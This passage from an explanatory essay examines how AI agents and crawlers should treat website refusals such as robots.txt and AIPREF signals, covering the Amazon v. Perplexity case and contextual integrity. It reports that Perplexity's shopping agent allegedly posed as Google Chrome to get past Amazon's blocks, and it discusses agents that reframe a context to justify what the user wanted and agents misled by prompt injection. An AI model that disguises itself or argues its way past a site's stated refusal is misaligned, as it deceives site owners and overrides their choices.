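A refusal may also reflect a default that the site's owner never considered. Cloudflare uses a standard line to refuse AI training on behalf of millions of domains, and an agent cannot tell whether an owner chose that line or has never seen it. In *Re: -04 drafts for evaluation* (2025), Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive said the result could be "messy and harmful to end users" if robots.txt carried the vocabulary. Suresh Krishnan, one of the group's chairs, answered that the group's charter also covers HTTP headers. Headers can vary from page to page, but that helps only if someone sets them.

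A default setting is weaker evidence of a site owner's wishes than a rule the owner wrote. But if AI companies could disregard any refusal that might be a default, they could dismiss almost every refusal they disliked, and they have an obvious stake in doing so. An owner can also change an unwanted default more easily than discover that a company has disregarded a deliberate choice. This argument assumes that owners know the setting exists, and many do not.

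### Refusals that protect the site from scrutiny

If the medicine's maker ran the patient forum, the same line that protects patients would keep their complaints out of AI answers, and nothing in "ai-use=n" would reveal the motive. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in June 2026 that automated access helps journalists and watchdogs find security flaws and investigate discrimination, lets archives preserve old pages and helps shoppers compare prices. Badii, Bailey and Levy argued in a draft submitted to the IETF in November 2025 that blanket prohibitions risk building a "chilling effect" into the web before any legal safeguard can apply. Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, had written to the list in July 2025 under the subject *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*.

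An agent that defers by default can still make exceptions in such cases. The 2025 text reproduced by Open Future listed free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility as priorities that could justify ignoring a preference. A journalist's agent investigating the drug maker could rely on free expression, but reading the same page would not give an ordinary assistant that justification.

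Price comparison is a harder case because it is not on that list. If a shop refused AI Use to keep comparison agents away, an agent that followed the list strictly would comply, which would hurt shoppers. Defenders of deference must either add consumers' interests to the list or accept that result. Adding exceptions is also difficult, because each one requires the agent to judge whose interests count. In April, one AIPREF participant wanted to keep a list of examples so that cautious libraries and universities would feel free to act. Another strongly opposed formal exclusions, saying that the group had no mandate to set policy on access.

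### What silence should mean

An agent can defer only to a wish that someone has stated. Most of the startup sites that Mehri and colleagues checked had no rules for AI crawlers, and under AIPREF such silence counts as "unknown", which the operator may treat as it likes. In *Re: WG Last Call*, sent during the September 2025 last call, Mark Nottingham (2025) listed "Defaults" and the difference between "unknown" and "allowed" among the open issues. The question was still under discussion on November 5, 2026, when JF Farny wrote to the mailing list to distinguish having no preference from a default of "allowed" and from a preference in favor.

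The case for treating a site's silence as permission is that people generally put pages on the open web to have them read, and search engines have long worked on that basis. But this protects only owners who know how to object, and most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey had never heard of robots.txt. Treating silence as refusal would protect them, but it would also remove many small sites from AI answers because nobody had edited a file, including many whose owners would welcome the attention.

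If an owner uses Kelley's entry to refuse training, that isn't evidence that they accept AI-written answers, because the entry offers no way to refuse anything except training. Leaving "ai-use" out of an AIPREF line would be somewhat better evidence of indifference, since the owner could have included it, but a hosting company may have written the line rather than the owner.

The arguments from exchange and scale still apply to a site that has published no preference, since it can lose the same visit to an AI answer as a site that has. One reasonable policy is to treat the lack of a stated preference as permission for uses with little lasting effect, such as reading one thread to answer one question, and to ask before training a model, which is hard to undo. An operator that adopts this policy has to weigh the consequences of each use without guidance from the site's file.

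## The case for acting as the user's tool

A web browser doesn't check robots.txt before it displays a page, or ask the site before it enlarges the text, translates a paragraph or reads the page aloud to a blind user. Some people also install ad blockers. Site owners may dislike that, but readers generally decide for themselves how to read a page that a site has sent them. On the tool view, an AI agent working for one person is another piece of reading software. If the user may open a thread on the patient forum, the user may also have an agent open and summarize it, even if the forum's robots.txt disallows it.

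For robots.txt, the argument can rest on the file's original purpose, which was to stop crawlers from overloading servers. One person's request for one page doesn't cause that problem. An owner who wrote "Disallow: /" in 2010 was probably thinking of search engines, and the line is hard to interpret as a rule about how visitors may read the site.

This argument doesn't work against the newer signals. The forum's owners wrote "ai-use=n" with AI-written answers in mind, so an operator can't claim that they meant it for someone else. The same is true of a robots.txt group that names ChatGPT-User, because that program fetches pages only at a user's request. To justify ignoring these refusals, an operator has to make the stronger claim that people may use any software they like on a page they are free to read, even when the site has clearly objected. Keller and Thomson concede part of this claim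 in draft 08, which exempts material that users provide directly, although the working group has not settled whether providing an address counts (issue 249).

Defenders of the bolder claim worry that if it were false, websites could control how people read. A site that can refuse summaries could try to refuse translation next. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free speech cases, points out that the tools journalists and researchers use to study online platforms often rely on users who voluntarily share access to their accounts.

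A site could refuse AI answers and still accommodate blind readers, so refusing one use need not lead to refusing others. The 2025 AIPREF text made this kind of exception for accessibility. But someone then has to decide which reading aids qualify. A person with a brain injury may need a summary as much as a blind person needs a screen reader, and neither should have to prove that need to a website.

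### What AI companies promise

Several AI companies have written the tool view into the documentation for their user-triggered fetchers.

| Operator | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it, so sites can block the fetcher |
| Google | Several user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignores it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
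| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass it |

OpenAI adopted its present wording in December 2025, when it dropped its earlier commitment. The entries for Google, Perplexity and Meta describe their documentation as of 2025. The companies that reserve the right to ignore the file all justify this by saying that a user asked for the page.

Anthropic's policy shows that a company can sell an assistant and still let sites block it. It may lose users as a result, since someone whose assistant can't open a page may switch to one that can. This gives operators a commercial reason to favor the tool view, so their arguments deserve close examination, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong. Operators' fetchers may also behave differently in practice from what their written policies describe.

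### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important legal test of the tool view has been a dispute over shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy things on Amazon when the user asks.

If a user asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which item to click. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers do much of the deciding, but on the facts before the appeals court, they never contacted Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's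 instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon said before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a "user-agent string" (the text a program uses to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon accuses Perplexity of presenting the agent's activity as that of Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed.

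The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. She called the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win, because it had refused permission and its customers' consent could not replace Amazon's own.

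Chesney relied on a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a social media company that had used Facebook members' accounts with the members' permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Power Ventures also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook told it to stop. No court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before Chesney did, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On March 17, two Ninth Circuit judges put Chesney's order on hold before it took effect.

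In the appeal, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association of publishers, filed a brief for Amazon. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one judge at the June 11 hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

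On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on who "accesses" a computer. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. They first considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's system directly, and concluded that it had not, because only the user's browser exchanged messages with Amazon.

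The judges then asked whether Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as its instrument. They answered that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges read that word as referring to a person. However advanced the Assistant may be, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

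The judges explained Power Ventures' loss by saying that the court in that case had assumed the company accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed authorization. They also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant did more than that extension, because it clicked and navigated. But with both tools, the company's own servers did not communicate with the website, and Ropes & Gray report that this fact decided the matter.

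Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the judges resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. They noted that Amazon's reading could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim also failed. That state's law defines access more broadly, but the question is still who gains or causes it.

The panel also thought the balance of harms favored Perplexity. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges considered the evidence for this weak, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

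The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open claims under other laws. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with customers. They were also ruling only on a preliminary injunction, so they judged whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far. If an agent were designed differently, or if evidence showed that the AI company had more control over it, a court might find that the company had gained access itself.

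On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the decision could "occupy the field" in an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on September 10.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions of use they had accepted.

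### What an agent should do when the law allows it in

The Ninth Circuit interpreted two anti-hacking statutes, and conduct can be wrong even if those statutes don't cover it. The court did not decide whether Perplexity ought to have respected Amazon's refusal, and the case involved no robots.txt rule or AIPREF preference.

The Supreme Court case *Van Buren* illustrates the gap. A police sergeant looked up a license plate for money, although department policy forbade such searches. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the Court held he had not exceeded authorized access under the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy limited the purpose of a search. The ruling does not make it acceptable for police officers to sell searches. On this reading, the CFAA largely ignores the purposes for which people use the access they have,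 and the forum's signal is about those purposes.

The ruling supports one part of the tool view. The judges had to treat the visit as either the user's or the company's, and they chose the user's. EFF defends this as technically accurate because users operate the browser. If the visit is also morally the user's, then the forum's complaint about an unwanted summary is against the person who asked for it.

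Responsibility would then move to the user, who probably never saw the refusal. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's post where the decision leaves Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could bring claims against them instead. He worries that if sites can easily turn their wishes into legal barriers, people will get into trouble for ordinary activities without knowing it. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's wishes, since Amazon had stated them clearly.

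A person who opens the forum in a browser can read a notice on the page but will not normally see robots.txt or an HTTP header. The agent can check both. If it is the user's tool, it should tell the user what it finds, much as a browser warns about an insecure connection. It could report that the forum has asked AI systems not to summarize its threads, and let the user decide whether to go ahead with the summary or read the thread directly. Defenders of the tool view can accept this without giving the site a veto. But too many warnings would train people to dismiss them, and the policies in the table include no commitment to warn users this way.

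Amazon also demands that agents identify themselves. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. Wu notes that Amazon itself runs "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. The case for openness doesn't depend on Amazon's record, though that record may make Amazon an awkward advocate for it.

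An agent's duty to identify itself is separate from any duty to obey a site's limits, so it could give its true name and still insist on its user's right to read the page. But many sites would use the name to block it. Wu defends Perplexity's alleged disguise on this ground, arguing that Amazon's block left customers' logins valid and targeted only their choice of software. The defense is a reasonable interpretation of the CFAA, but it goes too far as a guide to conduct. A reader's freedom to use a tool on a page doesn't obviously include a freedom to mislead the site about what is visiting. Disguise also undermines any arrangement in which sites admit the agents that follow their rules.

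### When the operator's servers do the reading

An ordinary browser handles a page on the user's machine, but ChatGPT-User and hosted browser agents work from the operator's machines, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect them. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites that users visit.

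Wu replies that where an agent runs is a poor test of whom it works for. AI companies are moving agents onto their own virtual machines, and a user who asks for the same errand gets the same result whether the agent runs there or on the user's computer. Wu would presume that an agent following its user's directions carries the user's permission wherever it runs. The agent's operator would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes.

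Goldman mentions a useful precedent, the *Cablevision* case, in which a company let customers record television programs on its equipment instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, a request for a summary of a forum thread is still the user's, even if the summary comes from a data center.

The reply works for a visit that serves one request. But a central server can also store the thread and use it to answer the next thousand people who ask about the same medicine, without visiting the forum again. A browser on one person's computer can't do that. An operator that reuses pages this way is gradually building a search index, and the first user's request is a weak justification for the later uses. An operator that wants to rely on the tool view should therefore discard the page after the task, or at least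 keep it for that user alone.

A local browser does not fully answer the objection either. Comet runs on the user's computer, but Perplexity's servers still examine the screenshots. If the patient forum objects to a company's AI model reading its posts, that objection applies to Comet as much as to a hosted browser.

### Pages that the user never named

People using a browser choose which page to visit by typing an address or clicking a link. When someone asks an assistant whether a medicine causes hair loss and the assistant chooses to consult a patient forum, it seems more like an employee using their judgment than a browser carrying out an instruction.

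Employees can also act for others, and Wu draws on the law of agency, under which their authority covers the assigned task and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. A librarian asked for material on a drug is still working for the person who asked, even if that person didn't list the books. If finding sources is part of the task, the user has authorized the assistant to choose some.

This reply shows that the assistant works for the user, but not that it must use the forum. Refusing to open a thread the user named defeats the request. An assistant that can choose its sources, however, can often get the answer from one that allows agents, such as a drug regulator's list of side effects, and the user loses little. The tool view is therefore much stronger for the browser agent, whose user supplied the forum address, than for the assistant.

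For a rare disease, the patient forum may be the only place where anyone has described a side effect. Skipping it would then leave the user with a worse answer, and perhaps a falsely reassuring one. An assistant that honors the forum's refusal could still link the user to the thread, because the forum permits search.

### What the operator keeps

A browser may keep a copy of a page on the user's own disk. An agent's operator may also receive a copy, and it has commercial uses for the material that the user doesn't have. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Perplexity, in its court brief, says it uses screenshots and page snapshots only to carry out the user's task and, when necessary, to find software errors, and deletes them automatically within 30 days. Perplexity also says that the Assistant never sends it more than the user can see in the browser window.

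Defenders can build this restraint into the tool view as a purpose limit that comes from the user instead of the site. According to Wu, a user who asks an agent to buy something plausibly agrees to the processing needed for the purchase, but not to the company's use of their account for its own projects. By the same reasoning, the operator may use a thread from the patient forum only to answer the user. It would have to leave the thread out of its training data even if the forum had never written "train-ai=n".

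A site cannot always check whether an agent obeys that limit. Wu argues that a platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and learn the rest from evidence exchanged in a lawsuit. Requests can reveal an agent collecting extra pages, but not an operator training a model on a saved screenshot, because the training sends the site no further request. A small forum is also unlikely to sue to find out about such training.

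More is at stake when an agent uses sensitive accounts. Constantin reports Amazon's claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta had already said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Neither the site nor the user can easily tell from outside which company is right. Under the tool view, both have to trust the operator, so the view is most persuasive when the operator can't see or keep the data.

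### One request and many sites

A short question can send an agent to dozens of pages. If the user asks for every reported side effect of a medicine, the agent may search several forums, open each relevant thread and follow the links inside. The user named none of these pages and will look at few of them, so at some point the agent is doing what crawlers do.

Defenders reply that a determined person could open the same pages in separate tabs, and that the agent just saves time. That doesn't address the concerns of site owners who object to losing readers, or of those who tolerated thorough copying by individuals only because few people had the patience for it.

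Goldman recalls an older dispute in which users' control of the software did not settle who was responsible. RMG gave ticket brokers a program for buying scarce tickets from Ticketmaster. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the program themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. The brokers controlled the program, but it let them buy tickets faster than ordinary buyers could, and RMG helped them get around Ticketmaster's defenses.

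An agent that opens one thread at a patient's request is very different from that case. But suppose the patient tells it to return every night and copy each new post about the medicine into a private archive. The agent still follows only one user's instructions, yet it now collects the forum's threads in bulk on a schedule, and robots.txt was written for that kind of visitor.

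## The case for judging by context

Deference lets the forum's operators decide what happens to the threads, and the tool view lets the reader decide. Neither view gives much weight to what the patients expected when they described their symptoms to one another. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, an agent should start from those expectations.

The theory grew out of the question of why many people feel wronged by street cameras and data brokers, which mostly gather information that people have not hidden. Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy because it breaks the norms of the setting in which people revealed the information. On this account, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and secrecy is only one way to achieve it, so a patient who tells a doctor about a rash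 gives up no privacy.

A forum post can therefore be open to everyone and still carry expectations about who will use it and how. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues against defending a video camera on the ground that any passer-by could have seen the same thing, because people in the street can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through the camera. Similarly, members of the patient forum can question a newcomer who replies to a thread, but not a company that has copied it.

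### Five parameters

Nissenbaum describes a flow of personal information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type and transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass from sender to recipient). Benthall and Cummings (2024) give a medical example in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*. A primary care physician (sender) may send the medical record (information type) of a patient (subject) to a specialist (recipient) when the patient requests a referral (transmission principle).

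Changing the value of one parameter can change the norm. A doctor must keep a patient's account of an illness confidential and doesn't have to share anything in return. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) suggests that if the patient tells a friend instead, the principle may be reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's problems. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people pay attention to all five parameters. When a description left one out, people interpreted it in different ways.

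Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but Nissenbaum lists many others, including confidentiality, notice, legal requirement and sale. Consent can come from someone other than the person the information is about, such as a child's parent. It may be necessary for sharing the information, sufficient, or both.

None of the five parameters explicitly covers use, which makes purpose-limited permission awkward for the theory to handle. Suppose a company crawls the forum once and puts the copy into both a search index and a training set. The sender, the first recipient, the subjects and the information are the same, so only the transmission principle can distinguish the two uses. The social research textbook Bit by Bit handles purpose this way in *6.6.3 Privacy*, which contrasts two ways of sharing mobile phone records. In one, governments of doubtful legitimacy get complete records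 for any future use. In the other, university researchers get partly anonymized records for the response to an Ebola outbreak, with ethics board oversight.

The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped to formalize the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to treat use as a separate parameter. Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules forbid that firm to send it the data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) cautions that the legal idea of purpose does not map perfectly onto the existing parameters. Applying the theory to a line like "search=y, train-ai=n" therefore already means adapting it slightly.

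### How the theory judges a new practice

When an AI assistant summarizes a thread for a stranger, it creates an information flow that the forum's first members never had to consider. Nissenbaum would describe this flow with the five parameters, compare it with the flow people are used to, and begin with a presumption in favor of the established norm. Her reason is that such a norm usually reflects a compromise people have already reached among competing interests.

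The presumption isn't final, because many new practices do good. An evaluator then compares how the old and new practices affect the interests of everyone involved, how well they uphold ethical and political values such as autonomy and freedom of speech, and how well they serve the purposes of the context.

That last comparison is the theory's distinctive contribution. In an ordinary dispute over medical records, analysts might weigh a patient's embarrassment against an employer's wish to hire healthy people. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's and defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning may support telling public health officials about an infectious disease over the patient's objection, since containing disease is also a purpose of health care.

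Critics could reply that practices often become established because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum accepts that this may be true and hopes a careful evaluation will expose it.

### What a signal adds

Under contextual integrity, the forum's "ai-use=n" is evidence from one party about the transmission principle. The refusal isn't a command, because the operators can't settle the norms of patient support by writing a line in a file. But an agent would be wrong to dismiss it, since the operators know their members and may have written it after hearing their complaints. A published refusal also shapes expectations, because a patient who learns that the forum has refused AI training may post more openly.

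The theory gives a second reason, besides the difficulty of undoing training, to weigh the operators' refusal more heavily than their permission. The posts are about the patients, so a company that reads "train-ai=y" still has to consider what the patients expected.

If the forum publishes no machine-readable preference, AIPREF leaves the choice to the company. Contextual integrity gives the company less freedom, because patients have expectations even when the forum hasn't stated a preference. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that people cannot understand all the relevant facts when they agree to a website's practices, and she wants substantive norms to limit what sites may collect and share. A patient who joined the forum in 2015 had no practical way to refuse AI training, and under contextual integrity, not objecting doesn't count as agreement.

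### The four visitors compared

Suppose the forum's members post on the understanding that other patients will read their stories and may share stories of their own. The first row of the table describes this flow of information, and the other rows describe what happens when each automated visitor arrives.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
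| Original post | A patient | Other patients and anyone who opens the thread | The patient | Symptoms, treatments, side effects | Reciprocity |
| Training crawler | The forum | An AI developer, then its model's users | Every patient who has posted | All threads, in bulk | No notice to patients; the forum refuses |
| Search crawler | The forum | A search company, then people who search | Every patient who has posted | All threads, then links and short excerpts | Readers come to the forum; the forum agrees |
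| Assistant | The forum | The assistant's operator, then one user | Patients in a thread the assistant chose | The thread, then a summary of side effects | A user's question; the forum refuses |
| Browser agent | The forum | The agent's operator, then one user | Patients in a thread the user chose | The thread, then a summary of it | A user's request for that page; the signal is unclear |

The training crawler changes almost every value. Patients wrote for people who could answer them, but a developer would use their words to build a product. If patients fear that, they may leave out details or stop posting, as Nissenbaum's worried patients avoid their doctors. A model trained on posts about rare side effects could help other patients, but on balance the theory supports the forum's refusal.

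Judging by context also covers cases that the refusal misses. For example, "train-ai=n" does not apply to an insurer that trains a non-generative model on the threads to score applicants' health risks. By the standards of contextual integrity, that flow is probably worse than training a chatbot, because few patients would want an insurer to have their posts.

The search crawler helps the forum by bringing in new members. Here too the theory agrees with the signal, at least when someone searches for a symptom or a drug. A search for a member's name is different, because an employer could use it to learn about a job applicant's illness, but "search=y" permits both kinds of search. Nissenbaum similarly argues that putting court records online can change the flow of information even though the paper files were always public. A search company that applied the theory might index the threads but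 leave out the usernames.

The theory may allow the assistant more than the site does. Someone who asks whether a medicine causes hair loss wants what many of the forum's readers want, and a summary without usernames reveals less about any one patient than the thread does. However, the user gives nothing back, and the forum has refused. The assistant should probably honor that refusal unless no other source can answer the question, as with some rare diseases. But if the user asked what a particular member had written about their illness, the theory would weigh against answering even if the forum had published "ai-use=y".

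For the browser agent, whether giving an address counts as providing the page matters less here. The user could have read the thread, and a summary is close to what members expect a reader to take away. The main difference is that the agent's operator also receives the posts. If the operator deletes them after the task, the information flows almost as it would if the user had read the thread directly.

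A patient's nightly archive of every new post raises another problem, even if nobody else sees it. Nissenbaum warns that people can combine data to infer things that no single piece reveals, and that the norms for the original data may not be adequate for those inferences. A year of one member's posts, each harmless alone, might show where the member lives and works.

Some of the information is about the user, since a question about a medicine suggests an illness. *Beyond Disclosure* describes an assistant that learns health information while giving health advice and later uses it to write an email to a colleague. The forum's signal does not apply to that flow of information, even though it may begin with a visit to the forum.

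### Reasons to override a preference

AIPREF's drafters have discussed exceptions for purposes such as accessibility, research and archiving. These exceptions rest on the idea that a site's owner can't foresee every situation in which someone might use a page. The working group has also considered exceptions for the public interest and for detecting illegal or abusive content.

These are reasons to act against the site's wishes. Contextual integrity requires an agent to ask separately whether they also outweigh the patients' expectations. Accessibility is the easiest case, because a blind patient who needs the threads in another format is the kind of reader the members wrote for. Detecting abuse, such as people selling fake cures, may require software to read every thread. Most patients would presumably accept that as long as only the forum's moderators saw the results.

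Research that might reveal a dangerous side effect has a justification like the one Nissenbaum gives for sharing information with public health officials. Even researchers with a good reason to disregard the operators' refusal may owe it to the patients to remove usernames and submit their plans to an ethics board. Archiving is harder to judge, because an archive could save years of advice if the forum closed but could also preserve a post that a patient had deleted. The public interest is the vaguest reason on the list, and almost any company could claim its product serves it.

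### Who decides

Under AIPREF, the company that receives a preference also decides whether to override it, and the site will rarely find out. A company could call its model a research project until it starts selling access, or describe a summary button meant for everyone as an accessibility feature. One safeguard in the theory is that the reason for overriding a refusal also limits what the company may do next. If it read the threads to find fake cures, it can't use the same reason to justify training a chatbot on them.

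Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that such a flexible standard would favor whichever side has more money and persistence. He imagines neutral judges applying the theory in disputes between companies and individuals. The judges would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, with no ranking among them. They would also have to decide what the context was. Nissenbaum has compared people who use a search engine to people doing research in a library, but Google could reply that its users are customers, or even the product it offers advertisers. An AI company could similarly argue that the patient forum is a public reference work.

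Diamantis adds that a practice that survives a legal challenge can become an established norm, and the presumption in favor of such norms then protects it. If assistants summarize patient forums for five years, new members may come to expect this, and anyone who objects will be arguing against the norm.

Diamantis does not claim that rival theories would do better, and Nissenbaum's evaluation does allow people to challenge an established practice. But the worry applies even more to AI agents than to courts, because a judge is independent, while an AI company that interprets the context for its own agent has a stake in the answer. This is a good reason to give signals more weight than the theory alone would suggest, since "ai-use=n" leaves a company much less to interpret.

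### Where the theory fits badly

Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information, so it doesn't directly address who should profit from a recipe or get credit for a news story. A recipe isn't information about a person. A newspaper that refuses to let its articles be used in AI-written answers is usually protecting its revenue, even if those articles name people.

Defenders could extend it by analogy, arguing that journalism has purposes, such as informing the public, and that a practice that left nobody able to pay reporters would defeat them. But this largely repeats the argument that AI answers break the exchange of content for visitors. The research on what people expect to happen to information about themselves also doesn't support this extension. For a recipe site, copyright law and the arguments for deference are more useful than the five parameters.

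Many signals serve more than one purpose. The forum may have refused AI answers to protect its members, its income or both, and an agent can't tell which from the file. Even if the agent concludes that the patients would not mind a summary, it has addressed only one of the possible objections.

The theory is hard to apply to AI training even when the information is personal. Benthall and Cummings point out that it usually describes one person's information passing from one party to another. When a company shares a model trained on many people's records, it is unclear who the subject is or what information has passed. They propose adding technical properties to the description of a flow, such as whether random noise obscures each person's contribution. With that addition, patients could accept a slightly inaccurate count of members who report hair loss and still object to a model that might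 repeat their posts.

### Norms that nobody has settled

For centuries, doctors have sworn to keep patients' secrets, but people have had only a few years to form expectations about AI agents. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences.

In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia for three days to discuss the security and privacy of AI agents. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report continuing disagreement over whether researchers should revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. Some think researchers must discard it because agents operate where norms are not yet well defined. Others think its basic intuition is sound and only its application has to change. Jenkins and colleagues want new theoretical work in either case, partly because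 agents help to shape the norms and contexts in which they act.

PrivaCI (2026) took a calmer view in its report on a symposium of researchers who use the theory. It wrote that AI is straining existing norms and making the boundaries between contexts harder to maintain, but isn't necessarily creating entirely new challenges. The patient forum fits that description fairly well, because AI assistants are new to it but its members already had expectations about insurers, employers and curious strangers.

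Nissenbaum first presented the evaluation as a comparison between a new practice and an established one. After encountering many practices with no reasonable predecessor, she concluded that an evaluator can describe the flow and then consider interests, values and purposes without making that comparison.

Researchers can also ask people what they expect. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues surveyed more than 450 people about sharing information in education, such as whether a professor may give a teaching assistant a student's grade in confidence. They measured how much participants agreed and turned the norms they found into rules that software could check. The patient forum could ask its members similar questions and base its signal on their answers. The signal would then be much better evidence of what patients want. But a survey shows only what people accept, and members may have grown used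 to a practice that harms them.

Companies that build agents are also interested in the theory. Google organized a workshop on it at the CPDP privacy conference in May 2026, according to CPDP's *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*. The workshop presented the theory as a framework for teaching agents to recognize norms and for testing whether they do. One discussion question was how to define "correct" behavior when nobody can specify it for every scenario. If Diamantis is right, patients and website owners should help answer that question.

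### Reasoning toward the user's wish

An agent that weighs context also has a task to complete, and it can often describe the context in a way that permits the task. It might describe the forum as a public health resource, its user as a patient and the summary as research. Each description is plausible, and all of them support the answer the user wanted. People reason this way too, but an agent could repeat the same convenient argument on thousands of sites. Models may also misjudge norms without pressure to complete a task, and benchmarks like the one in *Capable but Careless* (2026) now test how well they judge them.

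Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that fixed rules block some legitimate information flows, but that false claims about the context can mislead an agent that uses its judgment.

Some designs make the agent's reasoning easier to check. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the agent records the parameters of each planned flow and judges it before acting. Google Cloud now compares agents' proposed actions with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. But checking against the user's intent won't protect the patients unless somebody also writes a rule that does.

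A simpler restraint would let an agent's reading of the context add limits more easily than remove them. The agent could decline to report on a named member even where the forum allows AI answers, but it would need a recognized reason, such as accessibility, to act against a site's refusal. It could no longer turn "ai-use=n" into permission just by describing the forum differently. The theory would also lose much of the flexibility that makes it attractive. The user who asked about hair loss would get a link to the thread instead of a summary, even if every patient who posted there would have been glad to help.

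## What crawlers do when a site says no

An agent must read a site's refusal before it can defer to it, override it for its user or weigh it against the norms of the context. Site owners can often tell how visitors behaved from the web server's log, which records the time of each request, the visitor's network address, the page requested and the name the visitor gave. Researchers can compare the log with robots.txt to calculate a compliance rate, the share of cases in which visitors did what the site asked.

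Published figures for how often AI visitors ignore robots.txt range from about 3% to 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### Changing the rules on a live site

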